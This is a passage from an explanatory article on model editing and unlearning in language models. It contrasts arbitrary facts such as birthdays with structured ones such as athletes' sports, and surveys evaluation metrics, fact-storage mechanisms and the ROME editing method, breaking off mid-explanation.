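# Editing and unlearning arbitrary and structured facts in language models

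## What do editing, unlearning, arbitrary and structured mean here?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, it stores many facts about the world in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Model editing changes a fact after training, so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. Unlearning tries to remove a fact. Developers want to do both because facts go out of date, people ask for their personal data to be deleted, and some knowledge is dangerous.

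The words "arbitrary" and "structured" tend to cover several differences between facts at once. Suppose a model has learned that the athlete LeBron James plays basketball and that a stranger, mentioned once in a local obituary, had her birthday on 4 March. It isn't clear which fact would be easier to change or which would be easier to remove. Only a few sports are plausible answers, so a small change to the model might switch it from one to another. But James's sport is connected to his team, his league and thousands of newspaper reports, and any of these might let the model recover the answer after someone has deleted it. The birthday has no such connections, but there are 364 other dates the model could give.

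### Changing a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and puts in a new object. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out three measures of how well an edit has worked, and later benchmarks such as *UniEdit* (2025) restate them almost unchanged. Write $f_\theta$ for the model before the edit, $f_{\theta_e}$ for the model after it, and $(x_e, y_e)$ for the edit prompt and the wanted answer. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt that the edit used:

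$$\text{reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}$$

Generalisation is the same average over rewordings of that prompt. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts, a set written $O(x_e, y_e)$, on which the model answers as it did before:

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O(x_e,y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

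*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edit changes the model's answer to whom Grete Stern married to Horacio Coppola. Asking the same question again tests reliability, asking for the name of her spouse tests generalisation, and asking when London's clock tower was built tests locality.

An editing method can score high on reliability and generalisation, producing the new answer however the question is worded, and still score lower on locality because it changes unrelated answers. *KLOD* (2026) introduces an editing method of the same name and reports that it reached 99.89% reliability and 86.47% locality on the question-answering set ZsRE, after 3,000 successive edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the same round of experiments, two methods based on fine-tuning (further training on the new facts) scored high on reliability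 and generalisation, but their locality collapsed on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts.

The reported success rates for editing may also be unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that editing methods succeed about 96% of the time under the usual tests, but six methods averaged 38.5% on realistic question answering. Much of the gap arose because the usual tests give the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it goes along and cut off its output at the length of the right answer, which hides later mistakes.

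Measuring locality has another problem, which matters more for some kinds of fact than others. The formula above compares the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, but many experiments compare them with an answer key instead. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 of the ZsRE locality questions. Its answers agreed in substance with the key on only about a third of them, and even within that third they matched the key's exact wording 0.5% of the time. Exact matching assumes that each question has one correct string. That assumption already fails for an answer like "MIT", which can also be written out in full, and it is even less suitable for questions with several correct answers.

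The common alternative is too lenient. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while a colleague, Mike, stays at the Illinois institute. The test checks only whether the model still rates the Illinois institute above the Massachusetts one for Mike, so it can miss an edit that makes the model favor a third university. The test ignores one answer when there are three possible sports, and 398 when there are 400 possible objects, so this kind of locality score may well overstate how local edits are for relations with many answers. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's whole distribution of answers before and after the edit, which avoids the problem.

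### Removing a fact

Unlearning has a strict definition that most work under the name does not meet. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for keeping to it. Start with the training data $D$ and a forget set $F$, the part whose influence has to go. What remains is the retain set, $R = D \setminus F$. Let $\Theta_R$ be the model that results from training afresh on $R$ alone, and $\Theta'$ the model that the unlearning method produces. Because training involves chance, each is a random draw, and the definition compares their distributions, written $\mathcal{L}$:

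$$\operatorname{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \leq \tau$$

The unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget set. Exact unlearning sets the tolerance $\tau$ to zero, which is rarely attainable for large models.

The result of applying this standard depends on the fact. If we delete the obituary and retrain, the new model can only guess the stranger's birthday. If we delete one statement of James's sport and retrain, the model will still answer basketball, because thousands of other documents contain the same fact. Even if we delete all the direct statements, it will probably still answer basketball, since it can infer the sport from his team. So a perfectly unlearned model may answer correctly about a well-supported fact, and a wrong answer about such a fact would be a sign that something other than unlearning had happened.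 It is also easy to list the documents in the forget set for the birthday, but close to impossible for the sport.

In practice, "unlearning" often means that the model stops giving the answer. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended to suppress it, which can act on the prompt, the model's internal states or the output. Yoon and colleagues would call these suppression methods "suppression", "refusal" or "editing", and keep "unlearning" for the strict sense. They also point out that a request to remove a piece of knowledge is itself vague. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

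They have a good case, but the looser usage is common. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026), for instance, makes small models "forget" a whole relation by training them to give the same object for every subject. This removes the information from the answers by overwriting it, which is editing on a large scale. The published experiments make sense only if "unlearning" covers both removing knowledge from a model and stopping the model from revealing it, with a note each time of which aim the experimenters tested.

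### Four properties behind one word

An arbitrary fact is one that a model can't predict from anything else it knows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally by drawing the correct answer to each question uniformly at random from a set of possible responses, independently of the other questions. Its standard example is a person's birthday. A structured fact is one that a model can at least partly predict from a pattern, a small set of possible answers or other known facts.

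Some papers call a fact "structured" if it is written as a triple instead of free text. *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way in a benchmark that compares edits from triples with edits from paragraphs containing the same update. This differs from the meaning used here, because a stranger's birthday written as a triple is structured in their sense but still arbitrary.

What remains is still a bundle of at least four properties.

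**Answer-set size** is the number of different objects a relation can take across all subjects. A low-cardinality relation has few possible objects (which of three sports an athlete plays), and an open-ended one has many (passport numbers).

**The number of correct answers per subject** is a separate property, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because "cardinality" is used for both. France has several neighbours, so "shares a border with" is a one-to-many relation, whereas a person has only one birthday. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) defines a relation's cardinality as the greatest number of objects that a single subject can have. Date of death should therefore have a cardinality of one, but 15% of the date-of-death instances in that paper's training data had more than one date.

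An older classification does not help much either. As *BEAR* (2024) describes it, the LAMA benchmark, a widely used set of factual questions, sorts relations into one-to-one (a country's capital), many-to-one (a language) and many-to-many (a shared border). Sports and birthdays are both many-to-one, since many athletes share a sport and many people share a birthday, so the classification does not separate a relation with 3 possible answers from one with 365.

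**Predictability from other facts** can come from a rule, another fact or a name. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right even if they never appeared in its training data. In the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) use in *Physics of Language Models*, each person's employer is chosen at random from 263 companies, and the location of the employer's headquarters determines the city where the person works. A name can also reveal the answer, which *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) mentions as a weakness of some LAMA questions.

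**Frequency** is how often the fact, or its subject and object together, appears in the training data. Outsiders can seldom count this, so researchers often use popularity, measured by page views or links, as a proxy. A fact's frequency doesn't determine whether it is arbitrary. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as a stranger's, but it appears in many places, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get it wrong.

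| Fact | Possible objects | Correct objects | Predictable from something else? | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An athlete's sport, out of three | 3 | 1 | Barely from the name, fully from the team | High for stars, low for most |
| Einstein's birthday | 365 | 1 | No | High |
| A stranger's birthday | 365 | 1 | No | Perhaps once |
| Working city in the invented biographies | At most 263 | 1 | Fully, from the employer | Same as the employer |
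| A country's neighbours | About 200 | Often several | Partly, since borders run both ways | High for large countries |

One theoretical result shows how these properties interact even when a fact is arbitrary by construction. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. They prove that, with 99% probability, a model fresh from its first round of training makes errors at a rate of at least

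$$\text{sr} - \frac{2}{w} - \delta - s(N)$$

where $w$ is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, that is, how far its probabilities stray from the true rates, and $s(N)$ is a correction that shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point, and the bound bites: if a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect errors on roughly a fifth of them. For an arbitrary choice among three sports the same term is 2/2 = 1, and the bound promises nothing at all. A matching upper bound explains why. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the data grow, some well-calibrated model can get by with an error rate of two-thirds of sr on the sports, because it guesses right one time in three, but only 364/365 of sr on the birthdays.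 The theorem is about mistakes and not about edits. Still, it is a warning against treating "rare" and "many possible answers" as one handicap.

### How much information a fact holds

We can measure the size of an answer set in bits. If a relation has $N$ equally likely objects, picking out the right one takes $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half the remaining options. Allen-Zhu and Li measure a model's knowledge this way, and give the example that a passport number holds more bits than a gender.

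For the facts that matter most here the sums are short:

- one of three sports: $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits
- one of 365 birthdays: $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits
- one of 400 objects: $\log_2 400 \approx 8.64$ bits

The last figure is for the synthetic data of Iofinova and Alistarh, who for most experiments draw each subject's object at random from 400. Each of these made-up facts holds about as much information as a birthday, so they are a fair substitute for birthdays in experiments. A birthday holds a little over five times as much information as a sport. Including the year adds more, and the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li allow 12 × 28 × 200 birth dates, or about 16 bits.

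$\log_2 N$ is a ceiling, however. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* found that some LAMA relations have extremely skewed answers. If 80% of athletes in some list played one sport and 10% played each of the other two, the average information in an athlete's sport would fall from 1.58 bits to about 0.92. Knowledge of other facts lowers it again. Writing $H(o)$ for the average information in the object and $H(o \mid K)$ for what is left once the model has the rest of its knowledge $K$,

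$$H(o \mid K) \;\leq\; H(o) \;\leq\; \log_2 N$$

A truly arbitrary fact, in the sense of Kalai and colleagues, carries as much information when other facts are known as it does alone. At the other extreme, the city where a person works in the invented biographies may carry several bits alone but none once the employer is known.

A birthday holds 8.5 bits whether it appears in the training data once or ten thousand times. The bit count does not by itself make a birthday harder to edit, because the editor supplies the new date and the model does not have to find it among 365. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra bits make editing harder in practice. They do affect how to interpret a correct answer after a removal. A model that has lost an athlete's sport will still guess it a third of the time if the three sports are equally common, but a model that gives the correct birthday almost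 certainly still has the fact.

### Memorisation and rules of thumb

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a related distinction in December 2023. They had tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, without fully succeeding. They argued that the task itself was partly why this was difficult.

In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is almost no help in predicting which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, a learner can find rules that apply to new cases. The team describes this difference in terms of features. A microfeature applies to a single example or a small cluster ("is Michael Jordan"), and a macrofeature applies to many examples ("first name is George"). Pure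 memorisation tasks have macrofeatures, but none that help predict the answer.

They called the class between the two "memorisation with rules of thumb". Their example is English plurals, where adding "s" works most of the time but the plural of "child" has to be memorised. The class also includes pairs of correlated facts. For example, in a scatter of coloured shapes, there may be no rule that predicts a point's colour or shape, but blue points are nearly always circles. A learner needs less capacity to store both facts together than to store them separately.

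The three classes sort facts by predictability alone, and an athlete's sport does not fit neatly into the structured class. The researchers chose the task because it seemed close to pure memorisation. A simple classifier that sees only the last piece of an athlete's name does better than an uninformed guess, and the cultural origin of a name may hint at a sport. But the model was far more accurate than the researchers thought such hints could make it. Given only the name, then, the sport is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, and differs mainly in having three possible answers instead of 365. Once the model has also learned the athlete's team, the sport follows from the team and becomes a supported fact, unlike a birthday.

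If an experiment finds sports easier to edit than birthdays, the cause could therefore be the smaller answer set, the support from other facts, or the athletes' fame. Synthetic data can separate these causes, but doesn't always. Iofinova and Alistarh run one set of experiments where all facts are independent and another where a subject's first relation completely determines the second. For simplicity, they made the two linked relations binary. The linked facts are more predictable than the standard facts, which have 400 possible objects, but their answer set is also 200 times smaller, so either property could explain a difference in how well they edit.

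## How does a language model store arbitrary facts and structured ones?

Counting bits gives the minimum space a model needs to store a person's birthday or sport. It doesn't show where the model stores the fact, or whether it stores birthdays and sports in the same way. These details matter for editing because an edit has to change what the model actually stores.

The models covered here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to certain input vectors by adding its own fixed vector to the token's vector.

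### From a name to an answer

Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced how Pythia 2.8B completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player, so the model first has to combine the names. Attention heads in the first two layers copy the first name to the surname's position. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) then convert the pair of names into a vector that carries the athlete's attributes. By the end of layer 6, a linear classifier can read the sport from that vector. Finally, attention heads in the middle and later layers copy the sport from the surname's position to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

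A transformer processes text from left to right, so the middle stage, which runs at the surname, can't depend on the later words "plays the sport of". It has to retrieve whatever the model stores about Jordan, and later layers select from that. The selection can be crude, since the heads that extract the sport do so even when the question is about something else about the athlete.

The lookup itself did not need most of the network. The team reduced it to five MLP layers that took the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector as input, and the reduced model still recalled the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Pythia 2.8B is small and old, but *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of recall have converged on much the same sequence.

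### Why the lookup resisted explanation

The team wanted to know how those five layers work, neuron by neuron, and mostly failed. They tested two hypotheses.

The simpler one was that individual neurons recognise names. A neuron can act as an AND gate, switching on only when both parts of a name are present:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Each such neuron would be used for several athletes and would output all the facts the model stores about them. If so, the five layers should work in parallel, and the same neurons should matter for every fact about a given athlete.

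Neither prediction held. When the team cut the connections between the MLP layers, performance fell, so later layers were using the output of earlier ones. The team also switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts the model had learned about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. In a third test, the median neuron computed about 23% of the AND by itself, and earlier layers had done the rest.

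The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", starts from a problem with adding name vectors together. Suppose a neuron gives each name a score $w$ and switches on when the total passes a threshold $t$. If it switches on for two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

$$(w_{\text{Michael}} + w_{\text{Duncan}}) + (w_{\text{Tim}} + w_{\text{Jordan}}) > 2t$$

and it must also switch on for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, whoever they are. To avoid this, the early layers could scramble each full name into a vector unlike any other (the hash), and later layers could map the scrambled vectors to sports (the lookup).

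The evidence was mixed. Most of the MLP layers went 60% to 70% of the way to removing the additive structure of the names. But if the early layers only scrambled the names, the sport should not have been detectable until the lookup began. Classifiers trained on successive layers instead found the sport more and more easily all the way through, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which a pure hash would not do. The team concluded that the strong version of the hypothesis was false and that a weaker version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, was very hard to test.

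The team largely blamed the task, which is close to pure memorisation. A table of names and sports has no intermediate results to look for, so training can settle on any of many tangled arrangements that give the right answers. The team got no further with small networks trained to map pairs of integers to random yes-or-no labels, despite knowing all the training data, which suggests that the difficulty came from memorisation rather than the messiness of real names. However, the team did not study a matching set of rule-governed facts in the same model. They also had only 1,500 athletes to compare with about 50,000 neurons, which means many different explanations could fit the results.

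### Neurons for entities and for answers

The team found no sign of a separate neuron for each athlete, which would have made the lookup easy to interpret and edit. They also expected Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts in all, too many for each to have its own neuron in the five layers. The results for Michael Jordan are also evidence against a weaker hypothesis, that a fixed group of neurons holds everything about him.

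The team did find one neuron, in layer 5, that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it responded more to the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing the neuron's output with its average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified information that earlier layers had already extracted, but it still responded more to the baseball player 83% of the time after the team removed that part of its input.

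Besides baseball, the neuron sometimes responded to other sports such as cricket, to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", and to the "goal" in "football goalkeeping". Because the model used it for every baseball player, changing it would be a poor way to edit a single player's sport.

A neuron like this is useful because thousands of athletes share the answer, whereas a neuron for "born on 4 March" would apply to about one person in 365. Relations with few possible answers may therefore be more likely to get dedicated neurons, but this is a guess because the team studied only sports.

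### Facts as associations in the weights

If single neurons are the wrong unit, one can ask instead how many facts a network could hold and in what form. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat the weights as an associative memory. Give each subject $x$ a fixed random vector $e_x$ of length one, and each answer $y$ another such vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, the memory is a single matrix that adds up all the pairs:

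$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

To look up subject $z$, multiply:

$$W e_z = u_{f(z)} + \sum_{x \neq z} (e_x \cdot e_z)\, u_{f(x)}$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference from all the other facts, and it stays small because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The model then picks the answer whose vector fits the result best. Nichani and colleagues prove that when the vectors have $d$ entries, the matrix can hold on the order of $d^2$ facts, leaving aside logarithmic factors. The matrix has $d^2$ parameters, so its capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

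The proof assumes that no two subjects share an answer. Without that assumption, the capacity of the matrix may fall to about $d$. When there are many different answers, the interference scatters over many directions. With a small answer set, such as three sports, a basketball player's small overlaps with every other basketball player add up along the single basketball direction. So for the simplest kind of memory, the relation with fewer bits per fact is harder to store, which is the same difficulty the hash was supposed to solve.

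An MLP does better because its neurons are non-linear. The main result concerns an artificial task in which a one-layer transformer must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. The model can reach 100% accuracy if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. But the proof for the MLP case still requires the number of neurons to grow with the number of facts sharing the most common answer. These conditions guarantee that a solution exists, though a trained model may need fewer parameters or neurons. In the main experiment, the number of facts stored did grow linearly with model size, but every relation had eight possible answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that number changes.

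A lower bound in the same paper shows what no design can avoid. Suppose there are $n$ subjects and $m$ relations, each relation has $A$ possible answers drawn from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and every fact is random. A model that makes no errors needs at least

$$n m \log_2 A + (1-c)\, m A \log_2 (V/A)$$

bits, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of the facts themselves. The second is the cost of learning which answers go with each relation, which the model pays once however many subjects there are. For a million people and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first term is about 1.6 million bits for an athlete's sport (out of three) and 8.5 million for a birthday. The second is at most 42 bits for the sports and about 2,600 for the birthdays. Almost all the cost lies in the arbitrary part, the link between a particular person and a particular answer.

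Language models appear to learn what kind of answer a relation takes before they learn the answer for each subject. For a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, Nichani and colleagues prove that training has an early stage in which the model ignores the subject and answers from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of some country. Such guesses would be right far more often for an athlete's sport than for a person's birthday, because there are fewer likely answers.

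### Facts packed into the subject

The associative account holds the subject vectors fixed and random. Real training changes them, and this opens up a different way to store facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, study a one-layer transformer that learns $n$ subjects and $m$ relations. Each relation is a random one-to-one matching between the subjects and a shared pool of $n$ answers. They prove that vectors of length

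$$d = 6m \log n + 1$$

are enough, together with a small MLP. In the construction, a subject's vector consists of blocks, and each block encodes the answer to one relation. The MLP holds no facts. It takes the relation from the question and passes on the matching block.

The logarithm makes this appear to need far fewer parameters than the associative account, but the total is similar because there are $n$ subject vectors. The facts are stored in the table of these vectors instead of in the MLP.

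When the researchers trained such models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, the models learned the same kind of solution through ordinary training. Vectors of 128 entries were enough to memorise all the facts. With the subject vectors frozen at random values, as in the associative account, memorising 16 relations took vectors of at least 512 entries. In the most telling test, the researchers froze the trained MLP, invented a completely new set of facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded them. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, which it could not have done if the MLP had memorised the old facts.

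The models' errors also fit this account. In models too small to store every fact, between 78% and 84% of errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as giving a person's employer when asked for her birthplace. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. In models with frozen subject vectors, 39% of errors were of this kind, compared with 84% in models of similar accuracy whose vectors were not frozen.

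Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same structure in five pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters, using real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. A linear map from the subject's vector could often pick out the answer from the whole vocabulary. It was most accurate for people and least accurate for films, and it usually worked best between half and four-fifths of the way through the network. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that the information is present in a readable form but not that the model uses it. The theory also does not yet cover structured facts, because every fact in the controlled experiments was random and every relation had as many answers as subjects.

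One result concerns facts that follow from other facts. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" a model has to chain two facts. If it must answer immediately, a chain of $k$ steps requires either an MLP whose width grows with the total number of facts or subject vectors whose length grows like $m^k$. If the model can write down the intermediate answer first, the required size falls to nearly that for a single fact. A model may therefore need little capacity to store the parts of some predictable facts, but be able to combine them reliably only when it writes out the steps.

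The associative and geometric accounts may be compatible. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that early and middle layers do something like a lookup, which adds attributes to the subject's vector, and that the geometric account describes the resulting vector. This fits the athletes well, because Pythia has no single stored vector for "Michael Jordan". His name is two tokens, so layers 2 to 6 have to build one.

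### Building a fact store by hand

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues worked out the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly instead of reverse-engineering a trained one. Their design compresses the subject's vector into a short code, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of facts, and then expands the code into the answer's vector. The number of parameters grows like $F \log F$ for $F$ facts, which matches the theoretical minimum rate. The earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed over 100 times as many parameters as a trained MLP and failed when the vectors were unevenly spread, as they are inside real models.

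Dugan and colleagues found that how tightly the answer vectors were packed together determined how many facts an MLP could hold. A measure of this packing predicted capacity almost perfectly, for both trained and constructed MLPs. An MLP could therefore hold different numbers of facts from two relations with 365 possible answers each, if the answers to one of them have nearly identical vectors. Dates might have such vectors, though the researchers do not report testing them.

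They also swapped one fact-storing MLP for another in a one-layer transformer. The model immediately gave the new facts, and its error on other tokens differed by less than 3%. When 10% of the facts changed, swapping the MLP scored twice as high as the best existing editing methods. But the transformer needed special restrictions to stop it from storing facts outside the MLP, and ordinary language models don't have these restrictions.

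### Relations that one linear map can read

The theories deal almost entirely in random facts. To compare kinds of fact in a real model, one can ask how simple the final readout is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation could replace everything the model does between forming the subject's vector $s$ and producing the answer:

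$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The researchers computed $W_r$ and $b_r$ from the model's behaviour on eight examples of the relation. The term $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same answer as the full model for new subjects. Causality is how often an edit calculated by running the map backwards changes the model's answer as intended. For example, the researchers calculate what to add to one musician's vector to turn "trumpet" into "guitar", add it, and check whether the model now outputs "guitar".

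They tried 47 relations on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that it already got right. Faithfulness passed 60% for almost half of them. Their figures by relation cover the full range of answer-set sizes:

| Relation | Different objects in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender associated with an occupation | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Athlete's professional sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
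| Musician's instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| President's year of birth | 15 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Next evolution of a Pokémon | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
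| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

At the extremes, relations with fewer possible objects have higher faithfulness. The 14 relations with ten or fewer objects average 0.76, with none below 0.56, while the four with more than 150 average 0.12. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to encode very large sets of names linearly in one layer. Chance also explains some of the gap, because a map that has to choose between two answers will often be right by luck.

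Among relations with between 10 and 150 possible objects, faithfulness ranges from 0.15 to 0.98, and the number of objects explains little of that variation. Comparatives and past tenses have dozens of answers, but they are structured because the answers mostly follow from the spelling of the word, whereas a Pokémon's next evolution is largely arbitrary. This is some of the best evidence that a model represents predictable relations more simply than arbitrary ones, but frequency is a confound, since common verbs also appear far more often in text than Pokémon do.

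Frequency in the training data is a serious rival explanation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of each relation appeared together in that data. The counts correlated at 0.82 with how well a linear map captured the relation. In models of 6 and 7 billion parameters, a good linear map formed consistently once the pairs had appeared together one or two thousand times on average. Some relations had a good linear map at lower counts, so high frequency seems to be sufficient but not necessary. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern, which is that when space is limited, training favours combinations that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token.

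By that standard, a stranger's birthday is unlikely to have a linear representation. The closest relation in the data, however, is the birth years of presidents, who are famous and whose birth years can be partly predicted from when they held office.

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues added a different explanation by testing whether they could predict a relation's faithfulness without using the relation. For each subject, they used the neutral prompt "… is known for" to estimate which words the subject's vector was disposed to produce. Then they checked how high the model's answer to the real question ranked among those words. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. A relation seems to be easy to read when the subject's vector is already disposed to produce the answer under a neutral prompt.

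Faithfulness was 0.88 for capitals and 0.07 for fathers, although both relations have about one subject per object in the dataset. This may be because Paris is strongly associated with France, while few people are known for their fathers. But the relations also differ in the total number of answers and the fame of their subjects, and there were fewer than ten capitals to test.

The number of possible answers still mattered at the extremes. The gender associated with a first name was easier to read than predicted from the neutral prompt, because there are only two options. Mothers, fathers and chief executives were harder than predicted, with hundreds of options and subjects that rarely share an answer. Frequency was a weaker predictor here than in the work by Merullo and colleagues. The number of documents mentioning both subject and object correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, and the number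 mentioning the subject at only 0.14. The two studies used different models and measures of linearity, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

I would not lean on the 0.74 too heavily.

The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models. An error in how the scoring handled numbers affected only two relations but would have cut OLMo's correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. The correlation is also much weaker for single facts than for relations. Within a relation, the median correlation between a fact's ranking under the neutral prompt and its ranking under the linear map was only about 0.24. One reason is that models mix up names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked word was a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblower work.

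A further experiment shows how the subject and the question combine. The linear map has a constant part, which is the same for every subject, and a part that depends on the subject. The researchers tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and it gave the right capital for 12. When they replaced its subject part with the one from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 capitals. The constant part alone gave none. So the constant part encodes the question and the subject part encodes many facts about the country, much as in the geometric account.

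### What each account predicts about editing

None of this work tests ordinary weight edits on birthdays against sports in a large model, so what follows is prediction.

In the associative account, an edit to subject $z$ adds one more association to the matrix, which cancels the old answer and puts in the new one:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})\, e_z^{\top}$$

For any other subject $x$, the output shifts by $(e_z \cdot e_x)(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})$. These formulas don't depend on the number of possible answers. Replacing one date with another needs no more storage space than replacing one sport with another, so the two edits should be about equally easy. The edit should also affect subjects whose vectors are similar to the edited subject's, such as people with similar names.

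In the geometric account, an edit should change the subject's own vector, in the block for the relation being edited. Other subjects should be unaffected. Any damage should appear in other facts about the same subject, especially if the vector has little spare space, and a relation with many answers should take up more of that space. Changing the MLP that selects the block would be a mistake because every subject relies on it. In a large model, however, the early layers compute the subject's vector from the name, so editing these lookup layers could damage both other subjects and other facts about the same subject. To tell the accounts apart, one could edit one athlete's sport and check whether this disturbs other athletes' sports or the same athlete's team and birthplace.

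When a fact follows from other facts, a model may work it out from them or store it separately. If a model works out the city where someone works from her employer, editing the employer should also change the city. If it stores the city separately, the edit should leave the city unchanged.

The results with linear maps suggest a difference between kinds of fact. Changing the subject's vector switched an athlete's sport 94% of the time but a person's father only 28% of the time. Those changes lasted for a single prompt and did not alter the weights. If edits to the weights behave the same way, they should work better for relations with few possible answers, or with answers that the subject readily evokes. The associative account gives no reason to expect that difference.

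## How do editing and unlearning methods change a stored fact?

If a layer works as an associative memory, we can change a fact by finding the vector that stands for the subject, working out what the layer should return for it, and altering the matrix to match. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this procedure into an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Unlearning methods usually have no new answer to put in, so they train the model against the old answer or disturb the activations that lead to it.

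### ROME: one fact, one layer

Meng and colleagues first searched GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for the place where it recalls facts. They took 1,000 facts the model knew and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one internal vector at a time from the run without noise. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, and MLPs contributed far more to this increase than attention did.

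ROME edits a single MLP in the middle of the network by changing the matrix $W$ that holds the neurons' output vectors. It treats the list of neuron responses as a key $k$ representing the subject, and the MLP's output as a value $v = Wk$ containing the information the layer adds about the subject.

To compute the key for subject $s$, ROME feeds the model 50 short random texts $x_j$, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the responses at the last token of the name:

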